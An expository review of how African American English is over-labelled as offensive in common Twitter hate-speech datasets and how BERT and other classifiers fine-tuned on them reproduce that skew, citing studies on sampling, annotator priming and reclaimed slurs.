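# Racial bias in hate-speech training data and methods for reducing it when language models are fine-tuned

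## Dialect, hate-speech labels and fine-tuned classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers sort online posts into classes such as hateful, offensive or harmless. Social media companies use them to find posts to remove or send to a human moderator. Developers train them on posts that people have labelled by hand. In the datasets researchers use most, labellers marked posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, as offensive far more often than other posts. Classifiers trained on those labels flag harmless posts by Black writers at higher rates than those by other writers.

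Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, illustrated the problem by running two pairs of phrases through Perspective, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English (AAE), scored 95. "What's up, bro!" scored 7 percent and "Wussup, n\*gga!" scored 90. Speakers of AAE understand all four phrases as harmless. Two hand-picked pairs don't measure the bias, and each AAE phrase contains a word that many outsiders consider rude, so the scores alone don't show how much of the difference comes from dialect and how much from swearing. The two overlap in AAE, though, since "his ass" functions as a pronoun here.

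In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that it will end Perspective's service after 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced. It offers no help with migration. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool, and they describe how Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts in 2023, the number that counted as toxic had fallen by 49 percent. The scores of 95 and 90 therefore come from a 2019 model that nobody outside Jigsaw can run again. Hartmann and colleagues list AAE among the kinds of text that Perspective over-flagged, and add that outsiders could never establish why, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled its training data. The most popular open alternative,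 Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, and its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone.

### African American English as a stand-in for race

AAE has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, and millions of people across the United States speak it. It is usually compared with Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in schoolbooks and newspapers. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, looked for three well-known grammatical markers of AAE on Twitter. Habitual *be* marks something that happens regularly ("I be tripping bruh"), completive *done* marks a finished action ("I done laughed so hard that I'm weak"), and *gon* or *gone* marks the future ("Then she gon be single"). Speakers can also leave out the verb *to be* where SAE requires it. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial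 Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, give the example "he woke" for "he is woke".

Software built on edited text also makes errors on dialect in tasks unrelated to hate speech. Blodgett and O'Connor gave langid.py, a popular language-identification program, the sentence "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" (*finna*, from "fixing to", means "about to"). The program classified it as Danish with more than 99.9 percent confidence.

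Black people have reclaimed some words that outsiders have used to demean them, giving these words a friendly or neutral sense within the group, though they remain offensive from anyone else. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, noted that some African Americans use "n\*gga" in everyday talk online, and that the form ending in *-er* is mostly associated with hate speech. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the form ending in *-a* in about 2.25 percent of tweets by users whose language resembles AAE, compared with 0.15 percent of tweets by users whose language resembles that of white neighbourhoods. A classifier that receives only the text of a post has no information about who is speaking to whom, so it applies whatever it learns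 about the word to everyone who uses it.

Researchers study dialect largely because they cannot observe race, which Twitter accounts do not list. But many African Americans do not speak AAE, or speak it only with some people, and some speakers of AAE are not African American. Sap and colleagues checked how closely dialect matched race using tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. They found a weak correlation, 0.21, between a tweet's estimated share of AAE and its author being African American. Findings about AAE tweets are therefore primarily about a way of writing, and they apply to Black writers only to the extent that they write that way. Comparisons based on dialect either leave out Black users who post in SAE or put them in the other group.

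### The labelled collections

Research on this bias relies on a few Twitter datasets from 2016 to 2018. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) lists eight popular datasets from the wider literature on biased toxicity detection, but only four of them appear in the work on race. Abusive tweets make up between 0.1 and 3 percent of all tweets, depending on the type of abuse, according to *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018). A purely random sample would contain too few examples to learn from, so each team that built a dataset used its own method to find abusive tweets.

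Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a lexicon of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. They collected the full timelines of the 33,458 users they found and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a lexicon term. Workers on CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. The researchers told workers that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The paper defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean or insult its members, but it gives no comparable definition of the offensive class.

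In the published version of the dataset, 77 percent of the tweets are labeled offensive and under 6 percent are labeled hate. A program that labeled every tweet offensive would be right 77 percent of the time, so high accuracy reported on this dataset should be compared with that figure. The shares also don't measure how common offensive tweets are on Twitter, because the dataset includes only tweets that contain a Hatebase term. Some of those terms are as mild as "charlie" and "bird".

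Founta and colleagues tried to build a sample closer to ordinary Twitter traffic. They recorded 32 million tweets over eleven days in the spring of 2017 and drew most of their sample from these at random. They then added tweets that combined strongly negative sentiment with at least one offensive word, which made up an eighth of the final sample. They started with seven labels, but workers in trial rounds could not distinguish "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged the three under "abusive". They also dropped "cyberbullying" as too rare. Their starting definition of abusive language covers strongly impolite language with profanity that may only "show intense emotion", so, read literally, it could include a delighted tweet that contains a swear word.

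Five CrowdFlower workers judged each tweet, and at least four of them agreed on about 56 percent of the tweets. Forty-eight percent of the workers came from Venezuela and 9.8 percent from the United States, so few can have known AAE first-hand. The paper describes 80,000 tweets, but the team later released more, and some are duplicates. Studies therefore report different sizes for the dataset. Sap and colleagues count 99,996 tweets, while Davidson and colleagues (2019) used 91,951.

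The oldest collection comes from Waseem and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). They searched for slurs and for topics that attract abuse, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist comments. They labelled the tweets themselves, using criteria that draw on critical race theory, and one outside reviewer checked their work. Most of the 1,972 tweets in the racism class concern Muslims. All of them came from nine users, so a classifier can do well on that class by learning those users' habits. Later in 2016, Waseem published a second, partly overlapping set of 6,909 tweets, labelled by both activists and crowdworkers. Some later studies merge the two, so "the Waseem dataset" can mean either the first set or the merged one.

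The class counts below come from Sap and colleagues for the first two collections and from Waseem and Hovy for the third.

| Collection | Tweets | Tweets in each class | Labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | 24,783 | offensive 19,190; neither 4,163; hate 1,430 | three or more crowdworkers per tweet |
| Founta dataset | 99,996 | normal 53,851; abusive 27,150; spam 14,030; hateful 4,965 | five crowdworkers per tweet |
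| Waseem dataset (first set) | 16,914 | neither 11,559; sexism 3,383; racism 1,972 | the two authors and one reviewer |

Studies occasionally use another dataset, in which Golbeck and colleagues (2017) labelled tweets by hand as harassment or not. It contains 20,360 tweets once duplicates are removed.

### The Blodgett dialect model

None of these collections records the dialect of a tweet. Researchers estimate it, nearly always with a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues built from location data. They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013 and kept the 90 million whose coordinates fell inside a US census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. The remaining 59.2 million tweets, from 2.8 million users, make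 up the Blodgett corpus. It has no toxicity labels, but bias researchers use it to compare how often a classifier flags text from each of the two groups.

For each tweet they looked up the percentages of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block group, and then averaged these over all of a user's tweets. The result is a rough demographic profile of the places a person tweets from. The model pairs each of the four categories with a list of word probabilities and treats every word in a tweet as a draw from one of the lists. At the start nobody knows which words belong to which list. The fitting procedure goes through the corpus word by word, hundreds of times over, and reassigns each word to a category *k* with a probability proportional to

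(N<sub>wk</sub> + β/V) / (N<sub>k</sub> + β) × (N<sub>mk</sub> + α·π<sub>uk</sub>) / (N<sub>m</sub> + α)

The first fraction is roughly the share of category *k*'s words, across the whole corpus, made up by this word. N<sub>wk</sub> counts the word's appearances under *k*, N<sub>k</sub> counts all words under *k*, V is the vocabulary size, and β is a small correction for rare words. The second fraction combines the tweet's other words with the author's census profile. N<sub>m</sub> is the number of other words, N<sub>mk</sub> is how many of them are currently assigned to *k*, and π<sub>uk</sub> is the share of *k* in the profile. The constant α sets the profile's weight. Blodgett and colleagues chose 10, so the profile counts as much as ten words of text. An author whose neighbourhoods average 60 percent Black residents starts each tweet with the equivalent of six words already in that category.

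A tweet's AAE score is the proportion of its words that fall in the African American category. Most studies count a tweet as AAE when this score passes 0.8, and as white-aligned when its score for the white category passes 0.8. Sap and colleagues apply the cut-off to each tweet. Davidson and colleagues (2019) apply it to each user's average score and then include all of that user's tweets, which gave them 1.1 million tweets from AAE users and 14.5 million from white-aligned users. Results from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable, because the second kind includes tweets that contain no AAE.

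To check how well the score tracks the dialect, Blodgett and colleagues tested it on 31 spellings that linguists had already tied to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Thirty were at least as likely under the African American category as under the others. The exception was "brotha", which has passed into general use. Habitual *be* was about twelve times as frequent in tweets from users with high AAE scores as in tweets from white-aligned users. But the three grammatical markers were most common in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, just under the usual cut-off, and became rarer above it, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

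A tweet inside the corpus can also score high largely because of the census profile of where its author lives, since α is 10 and the average tweet has about nine words. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore hesitate to call the two sets "AAE" and "SAE", and prefer "AA-aligned" and "white-aligned". The problem is smaller for tweets from outside the corpus, which have no location. Blodgett and colleagues start with equal weight on all four categories for these tweets, so the score depends only on the words.

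### Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its developers pretrained it on unlabelled text from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books by having it predict hidden words. The smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model a little further on labelled examples of one task. BERT is tiny by current standards, but the fine-tuning procedure has changed little for larger models. *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) describes the procedure for fine-tuning BERT to detect hate speech.

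Researchers first clean the tweet by converting it to lower case and removing user names, links and punctuation. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, keeping words in BERT's vocabulary whole and breaking other words into fragments. It also puts a special marker before the first token. The tokenizer probably breaks up AAE spellings more than others. Blodgett and colleagues found that 79 percent of the words most typical of their African American category were missing from a large standard dictionary, compared with 58 percent for the white category.

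Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer updates every vector using all the others. After the twelfth layer, the 768-number vector at the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole tweet. One new layer turns this summary into a score for each class. With three classes, the new layer has only 2,307 parameters, but fine-tuning also adjusts the model's original 110 million.

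The scores can be any numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the tweet is "I saw his ass yesterday" and the scores are 0 for hate, 2 for offensive and 1 for neither. The powers are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.09, 0.665 and 0.245.

The standard measure of the error in this prediction is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. If the crowdworkers marked the tweet as offensive, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. If they marked it as neither, the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. The training program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The push on each class's score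 equals the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest) minus the current probability. The label "offensive" therefore gives the "offensive" score an upward push of 0.335 and the "neither" score a downward push of 0.245. The label "neither" would instead give the "offensive" score a downward push of 0.665.

Mozafari and colleagues fine-tune in batches of 32 tweets and go through the training data three times. With a tenth of the training data, roughly 2,000 tweets, their best variant reached about 87 percent on F1, a score that combines the share of a classifier's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds. An older type of classifier reached 72 percent. The main attraction of fine-tuning is that it needs so few labels, but this also means that a couple of thousand labels from crowdworkers can determine how a very large model treats a whole dialect. The loss includes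 no information about the author or how the author's community uses a word. Where the workers marked a harmless tweet as offensive, the loss is lowest when the model repeats their mistake. If they did so often enough with tweets that contain "finna" or "iont", the model learns to treat those words as evidence of offence.

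## How racial skew enters the labelled data

The link between AAE and the label "offensive" forms before training starts. It can form when researchers choose which tweets to collect or when workers label them. If the AAE tweets returned by the search terms are mostly abusive, the dataset will link the dialect to abuse even if every label is correct. If workers mistake harmless AAE for offensive language, the link will form even in a representative sample.

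### Keyword sampling

A keyword search returns more tweets from the people who use the keywords more often, whatever they mean by them. In the comparison set used by Davidson and colleagues (2019), for example, AAE users wrote 7 percent of the tweets, but "n\*gga" was fifteen times as common in their tweets as in white-aligned users' tweets. A search for that word would return about 24,750 tweets by AAE users and 21,750 by white-aligned users, so AAE users would supply 53 percent of the results. "B\*tch" appears in 1.7 percent of AAE users' tweets and 0.5 percent of white-aligned users' tweets, so a search for it would draw about a fifth of its results from AAE users.

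Although the Davidson dataset was collected using a lexicon of a thousand or more terms, a few very common terms dominate it because search results follow how often people use each term. Davidson and colleagues (2019), whose first author also led the work on the dataset, accept that it over-represents African American English for this reason.

The search also determines what kind of AAE reaches the dataset. At least 96 percent of the AAE users' tweets contain neither of the two words above. An AAE tweet about a late bus gets in only if it contains a listed term, so "finna" and "iont" appear in the training data mostly alongside words that workers tend to mark as offensive. Other listed terms bring in harmless tweets. Sap and colleagues fitted a simple model that weights each word by how strongly it predicts each label, and "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" received negative weights. Tweets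 about baseball and birds probably make up a good part of the harmless class. Reclaimed words bring in much of the AAE, but tweets containing them are seldom labelled harmless.

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured the resulting skew in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. They merged hate with the milder negative class (offensive, abusive or harassment) as "toxic". Because tweets in African American English (AAE) were scarce, they set the dialect cut-off at 0.6 instead of the usual 0.8.

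| Collection | AAE tweets | AAE tweets labelled toxic | SAE tweets labelled toxic | AAE tweets labelled hate | SAE tweets labelled hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | 4,878 | 98% | 80% | 4% | 6% |
| Founta dataset | 1,265 | 84% | 26% | 21% | 4% |
| Golbeck dataset | 92 | 50% | 24% | no such class | no such class |

About a fifth of the Davidson dataset is AAE by this measure, compared with 1.4 percent of the Founta dataset, most of which came from a random stream. This is roughly the difference one would expect if the keywords disproportionately selected AAE.

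The gap in toxic labels looks smaller in the Davidson dataset, at 18 points against 58, but only because the keyword search had selected almost entirely toxic tweets. The harmless tweets better show what a classifier has to learn from. In the Davidson dataset, 20 percent of SAE tweets are labelled harmless, compared with 2 percent of AAE tweets, and only about 100 AAE tweets have that label. The Founta dataset has about 200, so a model fine-tuned on either dataset is trained on very few harmless AAE tweets.

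The Founta dataset is skewed even though most of its tweets were sampled at random. The researchers picked an eighth of the tweets for negative sentiment and offensive words, and this selection may have drawn in AAE tweets as easily as a keyword search does. If most of the 1,265 AAE tweets came from that eighth, the selection explains much of the 84 percent. If they came from the random part, the workers' judgements explain more of it.

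### Correlations between dialect and label

Sap and colleagues correlated each tweet's AAE score with its label, which avoids the need for a dialect cut-off. In the Davidson dataset, the AAE score correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and at −0.41 with "neither". In the Founta dataset, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive" and at −0.31 with "normal". Squaring the two positive correlations gives the share of variation in those labels associated with dialect, roughly 18 and 12 percent. That is more than one would expect if AAE speakers were no more abusive than anyone else. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, but they acknowledge that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms about swearing.

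They also found a correlation of 0.17 between African American English (AAE) and the "sexism" label in the Waseem dataset. But two users wrote 70 percent of the sexist tweets, so the correlation may reflect their vocabulary more than anything about AAE.

This method risks being circular because the Blodgett dialect model scores a tweet by its words, and some words that raise the AAE score are also words that workers mark as offensive. A white teenager who tweets "n\*gga", for example, gets a higher AAE score. Davidson and colleagues (2019) list this among the limits of their comparison. Sap and colleagues tested for part of this problem by removing every tweet that contained a given word and recalculating the correlations, repeating this for each word in the vocabulary. Nearly all the correlations held. Removing tweets with "f\*cking", which is common in every dialect, strengthened the correlation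 between AAE and "abusive", while removing those with "ass" or "b\*tch" weakened it slightly.

The one exception was the "hateful" class in the Founta dataset. Its correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing "n\*gga" or its plural, so most of the apparent link between AAE and hate in that dataset comes from a single reclaimed word. Because the test removes one word at a time, it can't rule out that a dozen swear words together account for the other correlations.

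In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of swear words as a group. They fine-tuned one BERT classifier on each of the two main datasets, then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with inoffensive words of similar meaning. This cut the share of tweets that the classifiers put in a toxic class by roughly 20 to 30 percent. The researchers also sorted AAE tweets by four kinds of grammatical feature, such as the markers that AAE speakers place before a verb, and found similar results for all four. Swearing therefore accounts for part of the skew and no single grammatical feature stands out, but much of the skew remains unexplained. Some of the rest may come from slang that the replacement list missed.

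The skew may also come from the tweets' subject matter. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) used a statistical method to group tweets by shared words and relate each group, or topic, to dialect and to the abuse labels. The vast majority of topics had no association with AAE. This is consistent with the corpus drawing its AAE from a few narrow topics, but it doesn't show whether annotators labelled those tweets correctly.

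### The priming experiment

An experiment that holds the tweets fixed and changes what the workers know can separate bad labelling from bad sampling, which none of these correlations can do. Sap and colleagues ran such an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace similar to CrowdFlower. They drew 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, balanced the sample by dialect, label and source, and collected five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions. Workers in the control condition saw only the text. Workers in the dialect condition also read that an AI system had classified the tweet as African American English, and those in the race condition read that its author was likely Black. A different group of workers handled each condition (110, 143 and 81 people), and each group was 72 to 77 percent white.

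The workers said whether each tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. The table gives their answers for the AAE tweets.

| Question and answer | Text only | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to anyone: no | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
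| Offensive to you: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Offensive to you: no | 60.6% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

Since the tweets were the same in every condition, sampling cannot explain the fall from 42.5 percent to 33.1 and 30.1. A fair number of "offensive" labels on AAE tweets depend on the worker not knowing, or not thinking about, who is speaking. The race condition looks more effective than the dialect condition in the first row, but it also moved more workers to "maybe". When Sap and colleagues counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as a half and "no" as 0, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both conditions. On the question about the worker's own reaction, only naming the author's race made a statistically significant difference.

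The cause of the change is less certain. Sap and colleagues point out that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and a mostly white group that has just read "likely Black" has an obvious reason to do so. This concern is stronger because primed workers read instructions stating outright that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. In the race condition, the worked examples included a tweet with "n\*gga" and one with "my black ass", both attributed to Black authors and marked as not toxic. Workers may have learned something true about the dialect or given the answer that the instructions favoured.

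To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which of the tweets AAE speakers themselves find offensive. If primed workers had also labelled those tweets inoffensive, politeness would be the better explanation. The experiment did not include AAE speakers' judgements, so it gives good evidence that context changes labels but weaker evidence that the changed labels are more accurate.

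The control group also provides a check on the original labels. Its judgements correlated at 0.59 with the labels in the Davidson dataset but at only 0.33 with those in the Founta dataset. The questions differed from the original ones, which would lower both figures, but the new workers still reproduced the Founta labels rather poorly. Davidson and colleagues (2019) wonder whether all of the Founta dataset's workers, nearly half of them in Venezuela, understood English well enough for the task. Foreign workers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Davidson dataset's workers were in the United States.

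### Annotators' beliefs and identity

A worker's own background, like context, might change their answer. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested this in two studies of people in the United States. In the first, 641 participants (85 percent white, 13 percent Black) rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. The researchers picked posts that were vulgar, written in AAE or anti-Black, with no post fitting more than one category. One AAE post begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". Participants then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including traditionalism, belief in one correct English, and racist beliefs, defined as denying racial inequality or resenting minorities.

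The second study was closer to how researchers build a real dataset. It had 173 participants and 571 posts, including 270 AAE posts from the Founta dataset, many of them with swear words or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post.

In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They rated posts in African American English (AAE) as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for under 1 percent of the variation in ratings. No attitude was significantly correlated with how offensive people found the AAE posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, mentions the two findings on racist beliefs side by side, which makes it easy to miss how much they differ in strength.

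In the second study, conservatives and people with traditional values rated the AAE posts as more offensive, and conservatives also rated them as more racist. The political difference in racism ratings more than doubled for posts that contained "n\*gga". Part of this may be a reaction to swearing, since traditional values had a correlation of 0.25 with finding vulgar non-AAE posts offensive in the first study.

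The researchers had expected white participants to rate AAE as more toxic than Black participants did, but neither study found this. In the first, the two groups' offensiveness ratings of AAE posts differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample with about 80 Black participants could miss a modest difference, and five clean posts leave little to disagree about. Still, the result casts doubt on fixing the labels simply by hiring Black workers. The studies did not select participants for knowledge of AAE, so they are not evidence against hiring people who know it.

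Both studies asked for personal reactions, whereas the workers who labelled the Davidson and Founta datasets had definitions to follow. Definitions should reduce the influence of annotators' attitudes, so the effects in those datasets may be even smaller. Specialist knowledge does not guarantee unbiased labels either. Waseem had activists label his second collection in 2016, assuming they would judge better than crowdworkers. Davidson and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier trained on it still flagged AAE users' tweets as sexist almost twice as often as those of white-aligned users.

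In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators mostly disagreed that AAE tweets written by people would offend them, averaging −0.96 on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement. This is hard to reconcile with a dataset in which 98 percent of AAE tweets are labelled toxic, unless that dataset contains a very unusual selection of AAE. However, the study compared people's tweets with machine-written ones and did not compare Black annotators' ratings with other annotators' ratings. Language models are not an easy replacement for human annotators, since 18 of the 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated AAE texts as more toxic than SAE texts.

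### Whether a reclaimed slur can be offensive

Researchers disagree about how to label tweets containing "n\*gga". Classifiers that predate the Davidson dataset treated every use of the word as hate speech. Harris and colleagues explain that the dataset has a separate class for offensive language partly to give workers a label for reclaimed words that were not hateful. Many workers used this class for tweets containing the word.

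According to Davidson and colleagues (2019), Waseem and two co-authors objected in 2018 that the word is so common among AAE speakers that labelling it offensive is a problem in any context. Davidson and colleagues agree that a system should not penalise African Americans for using it, but reply that the objection does not resolve the hard cases. White people also use the word, sometimes about a Black user, and a rule that it is never offensive would miss those tweets.

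The Davidson team's separate class partly achieved its purpose. In the Davidson dataset, workers labelled 4 percent of AAE tweets and 6 percent of SAE tweets as hate. In the Founta dataset, workers labelled 21 percent of AAE tweets as hateful, against 4 percent of SAE tweets, and "n\*gga" and its plural were the strongest predictors of that label. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the Davidson team's instructions alone, but tweets containing the same word clearly ended up in different classes.

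If a platform removes hate speech but not offensive posts, a Black user loses little when a classifier labels a greeting offensive. But many researchers merge the "hate speech" and "offensive" classes into "toxic", which removes the distinction that was meant to protect reclaimed words.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the communities that had reclaimed three slurs whether a moderation system should report texts as hate speech. For the n-word, six Black annotators, recruited through a network for Black people in AI, judged 100 texts, first supposing that the author was Black and then supposing that the author was not.

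The annotators agreed very little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.17 when they assumed the author was Black and −0.06 when they assumed the author was someone else. It was −0.025 on whether the word was reclaimed at all. Six people who work in or near AI research can't represent Black Americans, and the researchers don't claim they do. But if six members of the community can't agree on a label, a majority vote among them hides real disagreement.

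Annotators also wanted fewer texts reported when they imagined a Black author than when they imagined a non-Black one. Perspective gives a text the same score whoever wrote it. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who would report the text was 0.14 for a supposed non-Black author and 0.42 for a Black one. One text paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, but the score could not reflect that.

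This evidence counts against treating the word as always offensive, which penalises ordinary talk among Black users, and against treating it as never offensive, which ignores a distinction that Black annotators draw. The problem is asking for one label per text when the answer depends on the author. Annotators who see only the text have to guess, and the dataset records their guess as a fact about the word.

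### Wrong labels and unrepresentative samples

Wrong labels and unrepresentative samples both produce a high share of AAE tweets in the toxic classes, but they need different fixes. Better-informed annotators or automatic relabelling can correct wrong labels, but neither helps if the labels are right and the dataset has too few harmless AAE tweets. Researchers then have to collect more of these tweets or give the existing ones more weight in training.

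Skewed sampling and mistaken labelling are easy to confuse because correcting either could produce the same share of toxic labels. In the Davidson dataset, about 4,780 of the 4,878 AAE tweets (98 percent) are labelled toxic, compared with 80 percent of SAE tweets. Researchers could bring the AAE share down to 80 percent either by adding about 1,100 harmless AAE tweets or by changing about 880 existing labels from toxic to harmless. If they only added tweets, a classifier would still learn from every mistaken label on a tweet like "I saw his ass yesterday". If they only changed labels, it would still see hardly any AAE without a Hatebase term in it.

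The 80 percent figure is a product of the keyword search, since abuse is far rarer in ordinary tweets, so it isn't a sensible target either. The priming experiment shows that some of the labels would change with more context, and the word counts show that the sampling is badly skewed. None of these studies measures how much of the gap comes from labelling and how much from sampling. Measuring that would take a random sample of AAE tweets, labelled by people who know the dialect and know who wrote each tweet.

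## How trained classifiers pass the skew on to new text

A skewed dataset affects Twitter users only if a classifier trained on it repeats the skew on tweets outside the dataset. Researchers have tested this mainly by running trained classifiers on the Blodgett corpus and comparing how often they flag each group's tweets. The corpus has no toxicity labels, so the results show which group is flagged more often but not how many of the flags are wrong.

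### Five classifiers on unlabelled tweets

Davidson and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on each of five datasets: Davidson, Founta, Golbeck and Waseem's two. They used logistic regression, a much simpler method than fine-tuning. It learns a weight for each word and short phrase, then adds up the weights of those in a tweet. The researchers expected any bias to come from the training data rather than the method, and avoided pretrained models because these could add biases of their own.

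Some of the classifiers performed poorly. On held-out tweets from its own dataset, the Davidson classifier had an F1 score of 0.92 for offensive tweets but only 0.40 for hate speech, and it was wrong about roughly two-thirds of the tweets it flagged as hate speech. The Golbeck classifier found 19 percent of the harassment.

The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets each from AAE users, and did the same for white-aligned users. The table gives the average share of tweets that each classifier put in each negative class. The ratios come from unrounded shares.

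| Training data | Class | AAE users | White-aligned users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's second set | racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Waseem's second set | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem's second set | racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
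| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The Davidson classifier has the largest gaps, even though the keyword search made the toxic labels in its training data look fairly even across the two groups. Most ordinary tweets contain nothing objectionable, so a group's flag rate depends on how often it uses the words the classifier has learned to penalise.

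Davidson and colleagues had expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism and hate speech, since African Americans are often the targets of both. The only class that fit this expectation was racism in the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, which was assigned more often to white-aligned tweets. This is weak evidence that the classifier treats Black users better. Most of the racist examples it was trained on are about Muslims, and the two spellings of the n-word appear in only 4 and 10 tweets across Waseem's two collections, so it probably misses most anti-Black racism, regardless of who writes it.

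The Founta classifier labels too many tweets from both groups as hate: 6 percent of white-aligned users' tweets and 11 percent of AAE users' tweets. Founta and colleagues estimated that no type of abuse makes up more than about 3 percent of all tweets.

Mozafari and colleagues later found gaps in the same direction with fine-tuned BERT, so they are not peculiar to logistic regression.

### Tweets that share a keyword

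These gaps might reflect how often each group uses particular words. To check, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets with "n\*gga", and then only those with "b\*tch". They had planned a third test with the *-er* spelling, but only 61 tweets by AAE users contained it. The table leaves out spam and the racism classes, where the groups barely differed.

| Training data and class | "n\*gga": AAE users | "n\*gga": white-aligned users | "b\*tch": AAE users | "b\*tch": white-aligned users |
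|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 14.7% | 10.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| Waseem's second set, sexism | 4.0% | 2.6% | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Davidson, hate | 57.8% | 64.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Davidson, offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Golbeck, harassment | 8.5% | 7.8% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Founta, hate | 91.2% | 93.0% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Founta, abusive | 8.6% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |

Some of these shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent. The most likely reason is that the average for each class left out samples with no tweets in that class, which would make figures of 1 or 2 percent a little too high.

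Most of the gaps between groups shrink, and some reverse, when the tweets compared all contain the same word. The Davidson classifier puts more than 99 percent of tweets with "n\*gga" in one of its two negative classes, whichever group wrote them, so the rest of the tweet hardly affects whether it is flagged. AAE users get more of these flags because they use the word fifteen times as often.

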